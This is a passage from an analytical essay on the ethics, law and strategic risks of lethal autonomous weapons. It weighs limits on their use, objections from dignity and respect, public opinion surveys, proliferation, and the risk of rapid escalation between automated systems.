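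Heller's test can also be stricter than Wood's approach. Suppose that human crews in the invented example mistake only 5 per cent of bulldozers for tanks. On the night mission, the crews would attack 0.005 bulldozers on average, and the weapon would attack 0.03. The weapon would fail a strict reading of Heller's test, although it would attack a bulldozer only about once in 33 missions. Wood would also ask whether the crews were a feasible alternative and how important the tanks were. For a critical mission, Wood might allow a weapon that was less accurate than soldiers.

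### Torpedoes and mines as precedents

Defenders of the employment argument often point out that armed forces already use weapons without choosing each target. Heller uses such precedents to answer the ICRC's moral argument that the intention of the person who starts an attack should be directly linked to its outcome. In the ICRC's view, the link is missing when the user chooses only a general type of target.

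Heller replies that the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine can release the torpedo, which then seeks any submarine within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when one came close enough. Soldiers also fire at suspected positions to make the enemy reveal themselves, or fill an area with fire without aiming at anyone. Few people have objected to these practices on the ground that nobody intended to hit a specific target.

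Schwarz and Renic think these are poor precedents for the weapons that worry critics most. Those weapons would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics and act with much more autonomy. Schwarz and Renic also deny that programming a machine in advance is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of attack. Soldiers who fire into an area may not know whom they will hit, but they understand what it means to kill someone. Whether that understanding is morally necessary is a separate question from whether people can confine the weapon.

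Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) identifies more practical differences. Older weapons of this kind were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place near their operators, and had fixed target profiles. Newer ones can cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex or changeable profiles.

The CAPTOR does not fit this description perfectly, since it waited underwater far from any operator. But it had a narrow target profile and lay where very few civilian objects sounded like a Soviet submarine. The precedents therefore show that attacking a class of targets, without choosing each one, is not always wrong. They provide much less evidence that users can predict what an AI-based weapon will attack in a place full of people and vehicles. Wood's limits could make a new weapon's mission resemble the old ones, but the further a force relaxes those limits,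 the less the precedents support using the weapon.

### Weapons that learn and users who ignore the limits

People can confine a weapon in advance only if it still behaves as it did in testing. A machine that keeps learning after launch may change its own target profile. In the hypothetical example, its users could no longer rely on the 30 per cent mistake rate, so they could not calculate the risk even if they knew exactly how many bulldozers were in the area.

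Wood avoids this problem by excluding weapons that learn in the field, and suggests that armed forces probably should not deploy them. Wood also uses this exclusion to answer critics who say that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. Wood replies that these critics define autonomous weapons more narrowly, as systems that can learn or change in similar ways, and that most existing autonomous weapons are quite predictable.

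That reply is fair for a homing torpedo, but excluding weapons that learn in the field limits the conclusion that the concerns are about use. A rule against deploying any such weapon is based on how the weapon works, wherever its users want to send it. Roff, who understands human control as a matter of processes and rules, accepts a similar implication. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she calls a weapon that does not comply with the rules impermissible.

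Wood's position also implies some requirements for the design of other weapons. Users cannot set a time limit if the weapon has no timer, or restrict the target profile if the manufacturer has locked it. Wood acknowledges that a weapon with no limits on time or area could endanger a large region. Anyone who wants armed forces to rely on such limits therefore has reason to require that weapons allow users to set them.

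Even a weapon that does not learn after launch may behave unexpectedly. Schwarz and Renic warn that small differences between the training data and the battlefield can substantially change what an AI-based weapon does. A new camouflage pattern or an unfamiliar model of bulldozer might be enough. Wood replies that users need only enough predictability for the particular mission, and that even an opaque system can be reliable. Armies trust combat dogs without knowing exactly how they make choices. Wood's argument is reasonable if testing has covered conditions like those of the mission, but it gives a commander little help when conditions are new.

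The argument also assumes that users will act in good faith. Wood defends this assumption by arguing that people acting in bad faith will ignore any rule, so discussing what the rules should require would be pointless. That is convincing for a commander who wants to kill civilians, but less so for one who is tired, is under pressure to stop an advance, or underestimates how many bulldozers are nearby. Such a commander may intend to obey the law and still set the limits too loosely.

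Schwarz and Renic want people to judge autonomous weapons by what they do in practice rather than by what advocates say they could do. In the invented example, one daytime mission near the building site leads to as many attacks on bulldozers, on average, as eighty missions at night. A force could therefore use the weapon carefully almost every time and still cause most of the harm on the few occasions when it did not. Whether limits on employment are enough depends on whether armed forces could keep to them and how often they would.

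## Whether killing by machine is wrong in itself

Some critics think it is wrong to kill a person with an autonomous weapon even if that person is a lawful target and nobody else is harmed. They would still object if armed forces always kept to the limits and no such weapon ever went where it might mistake a farmer for a soldier. Better sensors, training or command would not resolve their objection, because it is not about mistakes.

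### A weapon that makes no mistakes

A thought experiment can separate this objection from worries about error. Ten enemy soldiers, most of them conscripts, hold a bridge at the edge of a village, and the bridge is important enough to justify an attack. The attacking commander can send either infantry or an autonomous weapon. The weapon aims only at lawful targets. It recognises anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and it never mistakes a villager for a soldier. The commander expects its fire to kill one villager by accident, whereas an infantry attack would be expected to kill four. The same number of enemy soldiers die either way, and the attackers lose nobody.

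No such weapon exists. Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could ever tell reliably whether a person is a combatant, but argues that we have to assume it can to find out whether killing by machine is repugnant in itself. An objection that fails in the bridge case may still be a good warning about real weapons, but the warning is about error or misuse.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, uses a more extreme case, the "ideal warfare scenario", in which states agree to let machines fight each other in a zone without civilians and to accept the result. Nobody dies, so Madock argues that such a war must be permissible. Objections based on respect or on acting for the right reasons would still imply that it is wrong, because machines are capable of neither, and Madock concludes that these objections must be mistaken. This argument works only against someone who thinks autonomous weapons are wrong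 whatever they attack. Most critics object to machines killing people, and destroying a machine disrespects nobody. The bridge case is a harder test of their objections because people die in it.

### Death by algorithm

The best-known objection is that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was one of its main defenders. Heyns argued that people facing such a weapon have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy", in words that Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote. The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2012. According to Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, it depends on the claim that respecting someone's dignity requires actively recognising their humanity, which no machine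 can do. The argument has roughly this form:

1. Every person has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as a mere object, and enemy soldiers keep it even when the law allows others to kill them.
2. A killing respects this dignity only if someone who can recognise the victim as a human being decides on it.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, nobody who can do this decides on that person's death.
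4. Killing people with autonomous weapons therefore violates their dignity, however accurate the weapons are.

If the premises are true, the commander at the bridge must not use the weapon. Leveringhaus questions the third premise by distinguishing two choices. The commander makes the "macro-choice" to attack the soldiers at the bridge, and the weapon makes only the "micro-choice" of which one to shoot first. Leveringhaus argues that micro-choices in war are usually arbitrary. When an artillery crew fires at enemy positions, often the only explanation for a particular soldier's death is that he was in the wrong place at the wrong time. If the crew did not violate his dignity, it is hard to see why the weapon would.

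A critic might answer that the artillery crew at least know what a human life is worth. Leveringhaus replies with the example of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew to a set of coordinates at 15,000 feet, released their bombs and returned to base without seeing anyone. They were probably not thinking much about the value of human life. On one view of the ethics of killing, the pilots' thoughts would not matter, because the target's status determines whether a killing is permissible.

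The table compares four ways in which one of the conscripts at the bridge might die.

| Cause of death | Does a person single him out? | Could anyone or anything notice him and hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | No | No, because the crew cannot see him |
| Mine | No | No, because whoever laid it has gone |
| Hostile soldier | Usually | Yes, for any reason, including pity |
| Faultless autonomous weapon | No | Yes, but only if he surrenders or is badly wounded |

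An autonomous weapon is much more like a shell or a mine than like a soldier. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they maim civilians, so the ban is little evidence that soldiers killed by mines suffer a special indignity. Still, many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing, so the comparison might lead them to think worse of these rather than better of autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such forms of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none does.

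That needs a slight qualification, because a shell destroys whatever is in a certain place, while the weapon examines the conscript and classifies him as something to kill. Renic and Schwarz think the indignity lies in this targeting process. They accept that a missile does the same to a human body whoever or whatever launches it, but argue that people should not be hunted by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. However, classification also allows the weapon to spare the wounded and the villagers. It would be strange if a weapon that examined people before killing them wronged them more than one that killed everyone within range.

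Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose argument Madock recounts, imagine two soldiers who obey the law of war: a racist who enjoys killing people he hates, and a sociopath who feels nothing. They think it would be wrong to send either of them to fight, and likewise wrong to send a machine, because it cannot act for the right reasons. But the racist soldier expresses a contempt for his victims that a machine cannot have. The sociopath is more like the machine, and it is much less clear that a commander should leave him behind if he reliably spares prisoners and the only available replacements would kill three more villagers.

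Leveringhaus's "Argument from Human Agency" is that something is still lost when no soldier is present, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire even when the law and their orders allow it. An infantryman at the bridge might let a terrified conscript run away, but the weapon would shoot him, since he has neither surrendered nor been wounded. The conscript has no right to this mercy, so Leveringhaus doesn't think the weapon violates his dignity. For the same reason, saving enough lives can outweigh the loss, and Leveringhaus asks those who defend autonomous weapons to prove that the weapons save that many. The commander at the bridge could reasonably think that three villagers' lives matter more than the chance that a soldier will take pity on someone.

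### An invisible violation

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a practical difficulty in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. Armed forces will probably prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders often won't be able to tell which mode it was in, so they won't know whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. The difficulty is greater for a legal rule than for the moral claim, because a state can easily deny a violation that leaves no trace.

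Baker also thinks dignity is an odd basis for a law of war. The idea that every human has an unearned worth called "dignity" became common only in the twentieth century, and the rules of war deal almost entirely with physical harm. China's written submissions to the UN expert group included nearly all the usual ethical objections to autonomous weapons except this one. The idea's recent rise is a weak objection, since people can discover moral reasons late. An important exception to the law's focus on physical harm is the ban on "outrages upon personal dignity" in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which applies even when there is no injury. But that ban protects people who are not fighting, such as prisoners, and extending it to how armies may kill people who are fighting would be a large step.

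### Whether dignity is worth more deaths

Heller's more serious objection is that if killing by machine is wrong whatever its results, states may not use autonomous weapons even when they would reduce civilian deaths and suffering. In the bridge example, someone who accepts the dignity argument would have the commander send the infantry, even though that would kill three more villagers.

Schwarz and Renic answer that Heller assumes without argument that duties and dignity have no force of their own, and that the costs and benefits of these weapons are easy to count. They also deny that critics have a romantic view of soldiers. They argue that the law of war was written for human beings, who are flawed but can understand the value of life and the horror of a violent death. A machine can understand neither, so it "makes no sense" to judge humans and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.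 They call the moral superiority of autonomous weapons "an article of faith".

This last point is a good reason not to base policy on the bridge example, but it does not apply to the commander in that example, who is assumed to have the better weapon. Schwarz and Renic are right that Heller's complaint is not a refutation. Many people think that torturing a prisoner is wrong even if it would save lives, and they do not abandon that belief when someone points out that people will die as a result.

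However, people who refuse to torture a prisoner fail to prevent deaths that somebody else causes, whereas a commander who sends infantry to spare the enemy an undignified death causes the extra deaths. The villagers have dignity too, and Dean reports that Jenkins and Purves use this point against the critic. The critic must therefore hold that the indignity to ten soldiers matters more than three villagers' lives, or that the commander should not attack at all. Calling off the attack may well be right, but that would also rule out sending the infantry.

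Sparrow has suggested another answer, that soldiers' actual record is the wrong standard. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy soldiers cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. That is true of negligence, but the one villager the weapon kills and the four the infantry would kill all die as foreseen side effects of a lawful attack, and the number of such deaths clearly matters.

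### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's own argument, which he published in 2016, begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In a 1972 essay on war and massacre, Nagel argued that war is a relationship between people. Hostility towards somebody needs a justification in facts about that person, so attacking civilians merely to influence their government is wrong. Sparrow considers how this might apply to autonomous weapons:

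1. Even in war, those who attack a person must relate to that person as a human being and acknowledge what makes him or her a legitimate target.
2. Only a person can have such a relationship with somebody.
3. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, no person has this relationship with the victim.
4. The attack is therefore wrong, even if the weapon has chosen correctly.

Sparrow does not think this argument succeeds as it stands, because it treats the robot as the killer. The robot could equally be seen as a tool, and the relationship would then be between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim has not even been determined. Sparrow sees some tension in calling the robot a tool, because the more a weapon's makers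 praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to call it a mere tool. But he thinks that at least some of the weapons now in development have no agency at all. The commander at the bridge, who knows that there are ten soldiers and why they are lawful targets, seems to have as much of a relationship with them as an artillery officer would.

Sparrow therefore bases his case on what sending a machine to kill someone expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. Which acts count as mutilation depends partly on custom, and customs change, but this does not make the contempt any less real. Dean reduces the argument to three steps:

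1. If an act violates conventions about respect, that is a moral reason not to do it.
2. Using autonomous weapons to kill people violates a widely shared convention of this kind, and the revulsion people feel at the idea is evidence of this.
3. There is therefore a moral reason not to develop or use them.

Sparrow thinks this is enough to call these weapons evil in themselves, but he concedes that the argument is weaker than many critics would like because it relies on a convention, and that people's revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar. He also accepts that autonomous weapons might distinguish military from civilian objects very reliably in the air, at sea or against tanks in a defined area, so they are not inherently indiscriminate.

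Sparrow still supports a ban, because he considers the strength and popularity of the intuition "sufficient justification to try to establish such a prohibition". Other bans began in a similar way. People once regarded chemical weapons as legitimate, and states outlawed them only after a period of moral argument. Sparrow also does not think that states must first see how autonomous weapons perform, because he objects to what their use expresses, not to its effects.

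Sparrow's argument does apply at the bridge, but we still have to decide how much weight it has there. Dean imagines an enemy who believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks the other side not to use copper bullets. If other bullets worked as well, ignoring the request would be disrespectful, even if the belief is superstition. A request to be killed only by soldiers of northern European descent would deserve no such consideration. Dean concludes that conventions of respect give people reasons to act, but fairly weak ones that respect for people themselves often overrides. This seems right, because the army should use copper bullets if the copper-free ones would be likely to kill three more villagers.

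The villagers might well prefer the machine. Some writers have similarly claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army because the army did more damage. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. That is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission, but it applies to the infantry as much as to the weapon. A commander who wants to show the villagers respect should presumably still care which of the two they fear more.

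### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz are less concerned with the single strike than with what happens to people who kill by means of a system. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. When armed forces kill systematically, by sorting people into categories and dividing the work into routine tasks, they come to see their targets as less than human and lose their own capacity for moral judgement.
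2. Both of these changes weaken the restraints on violence.
3. Killing with AI-based autonomous weapons is always systematic, and to an unusual degree.
4. Such weapons therefore degrade both the people they target and the people who use them, and they endanger restraint in war.

Renic and Schwarz take the mechanism from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres and identified three processes. "Authorization" lets people hand over their moral judgement to a superior. "Routinization" breaks the killing into small tasks, which gives people fewer occasions for doubt. "Dehumanization" makes moral rules seem not to apply to the victims. They argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three, because operators defer to a machine they do not understand, many people each do a small part of the work, and software reduces the target to a statistical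 pattern.

Their historical examples range from Britain's war against the Boers to the Nazi camps, though they stress that they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide. Two American cases are closer comparisons. In Vietnam, the US military measured success by counting enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to treat anyone in ordinary local clothes as an enemy. In the later drone campaign, officials first justified the strikes as a way to kill confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standard loosened as the killing became routine. Barack Obama said afterwards that the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to remind people "this isn't target practice".

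These cases are good evidence that quotas and crude categories can corrupt an armed force. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, because people chose the targets in all of them. Renic and Schwarz also mention that the dehumanisation in the drone campaign occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts from drone operations describe a disturbing closeness to the people on the screen. This partly supports their argument, since an autonomous weapon would remove the people who felt that closeness. But it also suggests that technology and distance do not deaden everyone's conscience.

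Much of the argument does not apply to the bridge case, where the commander makes one deliberate decision, knows what harm it will do, and chooses the option that kills fewer people. If the commander launched such weapons every day for a year, the decision might become a habit and the standard for launching them might slip. That would be a serious concern about how armed forces are likely to behave, but it is not a reason to think this strike is wrong. The remaining objection is that a machine should not classify people for killing. This is a version of the dignity argument, and the same comparison with artillery applies to it.

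### What the public objects to

Sparrow's argument, unlike the others, depends on what people think. His main evidence was a 2013 survey in which 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed weapons that choose and fire at targets without a human in the loop, and another 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. Dean points out that respondents were not asked why. They might have expected the technology to fail, or opposed war in general.

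A 2021 Human Rights Watch survey asked people why they opposed such weapons. Of all respondents, 41.9 per cent strongly opposed them and 19.4 per cent somewhat opposed them. Among these opponents, 66.2 per cent agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". They make up about 40 per cent of all respondents, a large minority but not the near-consensus that exists against mutilating corpses.

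*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine.

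| | Non-lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Fully autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

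In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, approval fell as the machine's role grew, and it fell most sharply when no human was involved. The fully autonomous lethal system came last in all nine countries. Even so, its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

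They also examined which attitudes went with support for the six uses taken together. With other attitudes held equal, respondents who scored one point higher on a scale of belief in AI's benefits to society were on average 0.45 points more supportive. The figure for a more hawkish view of military force was 0.17. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no effect, at −0.01. Its standardised effect was larger for the fully autonomous lethal system alone, at −0.17 compared with −0.02 for all six uses. Belief in AI's benefits was still a much stronger predictor of support for that system, at 0.74.

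Autonomy alone therefore does not explain public aversion, since people accepted autonomous jamming drones about as readily as other non-lethal uses. Lethality lowered approval somewhat, and lethal force combined with full autonomy lowered it most. The survey cannot show how much of this is due to expected harm, because respondents were not told how accurate any system was or how many civilians would die. People may also have been reacting partly to the destruction described in the fully autonomous lethal case, since no other description included any.

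Earlier research suggests that both motives exist. Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, whose work Jungherr and colleagues cite, found that some people oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction, while others' opposition depends on how well they expect the weapons to work. Other studies found more support for these weapons among people who feel threatened or expect an adversary to have them. A better test would be to give respondents a case like the bridge, vary the number of villagers who die, and count how many still choose the infantry.

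No survey could settle whether the dignity argument is sound. If killing by machine violates the victim's dignity, it does so however many people approve, and Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics. Survey data are relevant to Sparrow's argument, though, because it relies on the premise that revulsion is widespread. The 2026 results give that premise limited support. People in nine quite different countries all considered autonomous killing the least acceptable use, but an average rating near or above the midpoint is hard to describe as widespread revulsion. The average may hide a large minority who are appalled. The question also described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which might have made some respondents think of tanks. They might have judged a weapon that hunts individual people more harshly.

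### The dictates of public conscience

Public attitudes may also matter legally. The Martens clause, first proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899, covers situations for which states have made no specific rule. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in those situations. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons offend both humanity and public conscience, and so may be unlawful even if no treaty names them.

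Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. On a cautious reading, it means only that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it, and it helps courts interpret existing rules. On a bolder reading, humanity and public conscience are independent sources of law. Applying the bolder reading would require a way to find out what the public conscience dictates, and surveys are a doubtful one. The word "conscience" suggests a considered moral judgement, but most people know little about military AI and, as Jungherr and colleagues found, judge it largely by their opinion of AI in general.

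The survey's sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where people may see these weapons very differently. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the public conscience already forbids autonomous killing, though it is better evidence that a treaty against such killing would have some public sympathy, at least if the treaty left other military uses of AI alone.

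## Whether the technology makes harmful use likely

Someone who would let the commander use a faultless weapon at the bridge may still want states to ban autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has argued for a ban since the late 1980s, grants in *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) that such a weapon could sometimes do less harm than a cruder one, but he argues that this comparison wrongly assumes everything else will stay the same.

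The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that people who expect autonomous weapons to protect civilians assume armed forces will use them much as they now use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, more civilians could die even if the weapons identify targets better than people do. Russell therefore thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy. People who share this view worry about how many weapons one person can launch, how easily the technology spreads, how fast the weapons react, and how little the attacker's own side loses by using them.

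### One person and many weapons

An army attacking with a thousand remotely piloted drones at once needs about a thousand pilots. If the drones find their own targets, it needs only someone to launch them. Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018), in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, call this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and conclude that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

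Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Their owner could program them to kill every male aged between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. The killing could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon would be unmistakable.

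Launching more weapons multiplies mistakes as well as deliberate killing. In the example of the tanks and bulldozers, the careful night mission led to 0.03 mistaken attacks on average, so ten thousand such launches would lead to an average of 300. The proportion of mistakes would stay the same if the successful attacks multiplied too, but each weapon in the example met ten tanks, and no enemy has 100,000 of them. If the ten thousand weapons met 1,000 tanks between them and as many bulldozers per launch as before, they would attack 900 tanks and 300 bulldozers. The share of attacks on the wrong vehicle would rise from 0.3 per cent to 25 per cent.

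Care is also harder to maintain on this scale. If checking one search area takes an hour, checking 10,000 takes one person about five years of full-time work. An army could assign more people, but would then lose some of the savings in staff that made the weapons attractive. If it instead checks less thoroughly and sends one weapon in a hundred to the building site by day, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from 300 to 537, because those hundred launches account for 240.

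Recent practice is still far from a million drones. Fink and Westlake (2026) report in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration in Maryland by the drone software company Auterion. An operator marked five spots on a camera image of a tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk charges. Because the operator chose the tank, these were not autonomous weapons as defined here. The ten drones that attacked the field near Bakhmut come closer, since AI identified their targets. One person can evidently direct several drones at once, and part of that gain is possible even when a person chooses the target.

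### Cheap parts and copied software

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer compare the spread of autonomous weapons with that of nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large state programme, which other states can watch for and block. Autonomous weapons use sensors and processors that civilian companies already make. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal by hacking.

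A country that already builds remotely piloted armed drones can add some autonomy fairly easily. Altmann and Sauer count ten countries building such drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Less scrupulous users have an easier task than professional armies because they do not need a weapon that is reliable or can tell soldiers from civilians. Limits on area, time and target profile offer no protection against a group that wants to kill civilians.

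Russell gives the example of Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020, according to a 2021 UN report he cites. He regards these as autonomous attacks, although the word "remotely" leaves some doubt about what the drones did by themselves. Either way, the drones reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo.

The war in Ukraine suggests that the technology spreads quickly between states. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), published by the Norwegian outlet Tu.no, summarises a New York Times report about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target. This is one side's account of its enemy's weapons. The three people died because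 the drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station, so the case is better evidence that Russia is trying out such weapons than that AI chooses targets badly.

There is less evidence about non-state groups. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that advances in drones are lowering the barriers for extremists, and that defences and the laws governing them are struggling to keep up. It presents AI-assisted targeting mainly as a way future attacks could become more precise.

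### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such attacks. An arms executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires a charge into the person's head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study from the US Air Force's Air University.

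Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, called the film effective propaganda but a poor argument in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that engineers could build the drone. But in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, he objected that the film also assumes four other things:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
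- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already too common.

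Russell, Aguirre and colleagues answered that mass production had begun. The Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was in production with a launcher that held several. It still needed a radio link to an operator, but they expected output to rise steeply once one person could launch thousands. Terrorists could then buy such drones on the black market for less than the price of an AK-47. The Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion would probably have paid for millions of them. Autonomy would also make coordination easier, since the group would not have to train, house and transport thousands of fighters.

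Russell and colleagues recalled the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. The British had every reason to find countermeasures, but after 40,000 bomber sorties these were no more than 1.5 per cent effective. This shows that a strong motive does not guarantee a quick defence, but it is weak evidence of how hard small drones are to stop. Ukraine now hangs nets over some roads, and Tu.no shows a piloted Russian drone caught in one. Scharre was therefore right about simple barriers, but nets over roads do not provide what Russell and colleagues had asked for, a cheap defence that covers an area as wide as a city.

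In his final reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre mentioned two recent attacks by non-state groups, which used thirteen homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but still doubted that such groups could cause mass destruction. He attributed the remaining disagreement as much to politics and how institutions respond as to engineering.

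Choussat (2026), writing for AI Frontiers, argues that most of the technology needed for the drones in the film is already at the front, citing fist-sized reconnaissance drones and the Russian V2U, a semi-autonomous weapon that can track people. This makes an earlier sceptical argument much less convincing. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* quotes a sceptic who observed, about three years after the film's release, that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Russell has thus been largely right about what engineers can build and what states will want. As far as is publicly known, though, no terrorist group has carried out anything like the attacks in the film, so Scharre's doubts about scale still stand.

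### Escalation at machine speed

The danger that most concerns Altmann and Sauer does not require terrorists or bad intentions. It could arise between two careful states in a crisis:

1. Each state stations swarms close to the other's and fears losing them if the other attacks first.
2. Because people would react too slowly, each lets its software respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second.
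3. One state's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires.
4. The other state's software detects real fire and returns it.
5. By the time anybody has identified the false alarm, the two states are fighting.

Neither state can test this exchange in advance, because it does not have the other's software. Altmann and Sauer compare it to interactions between commercial programs. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which ended when the stock exchange's emergency rules suspended trading. Two hostile states have no authority above them that could intervene in the same way.

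During the Cold War, early-warning systems gave false warnings of nuclear attack, caused by sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by accident. Officers had between ten minutes and several hours, depending on the weapon, to check the warnings before responding, and they found the error each time.

States might give up that pause even if they would prefer to keep it. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to decide to kill. It would delegate decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) raises the concern that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

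Scharre has suggested keeping people in the network as a safeguard and negotiating "rules of the road" between states. Gubrud doubts that people would stay calm while their machines reported an attack. He cites a 1988 incident in which a US Navy air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Human error was the main cause, but the crew were also relying on a complex automated system under great time pressure. The case suggests that having a person present does not guarantee a useful pause.

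Altmann and Sauer concede that their mechanism does not apply when only one side has these weapons. Horowitz (2016) also notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, since these are less likely to accomplish the mission. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of Altmann and Sauer's mechanism, because the two armies were already fighting when they began to use autonomous drones. A long standoff between two states that both have swarms would be a better test.

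If the mechanism is real, it seriously weakens the view that limits on how weapons are used are enough. Even if each commander in the example chose a narrow area, a short time and a purely military target profile, and both weapons worked as programmed, the interaction between the weapons could still cause harm, and neither commander controls that interaction.

### When force costs the attacker less

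Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued that governments would have less reason to hold back if fewer soldiers came home in body bags. Asaro adds that leaders of democracies already choose relatively safe ways of fighting to win over a reluctant public, and fears that robotic soldiers would make this easier. Altmann and Sauer report that war games have confirmed a similar effect for existing unmanned systems. They expect the temptation to attack to grow if swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, because striking first would then bring a large advantage.

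Two principles of just war theory seem to support this objection: the expected harm of a war must be proportionate to the good it is meant to do, and war must be a last resort. Some philosophers share the worry but doubt that either principle counts against the weapons. Applying the proportionality principle would require estimating how many additional wars the weapons would cause, how destructive these would be, and how each would affect the next. Nobody has a method for doing this. The political theorist Michael Walzer has pointed out that even the effect of more restrained fighting on a series of wars is unclear, because it depends on how the other side responds.

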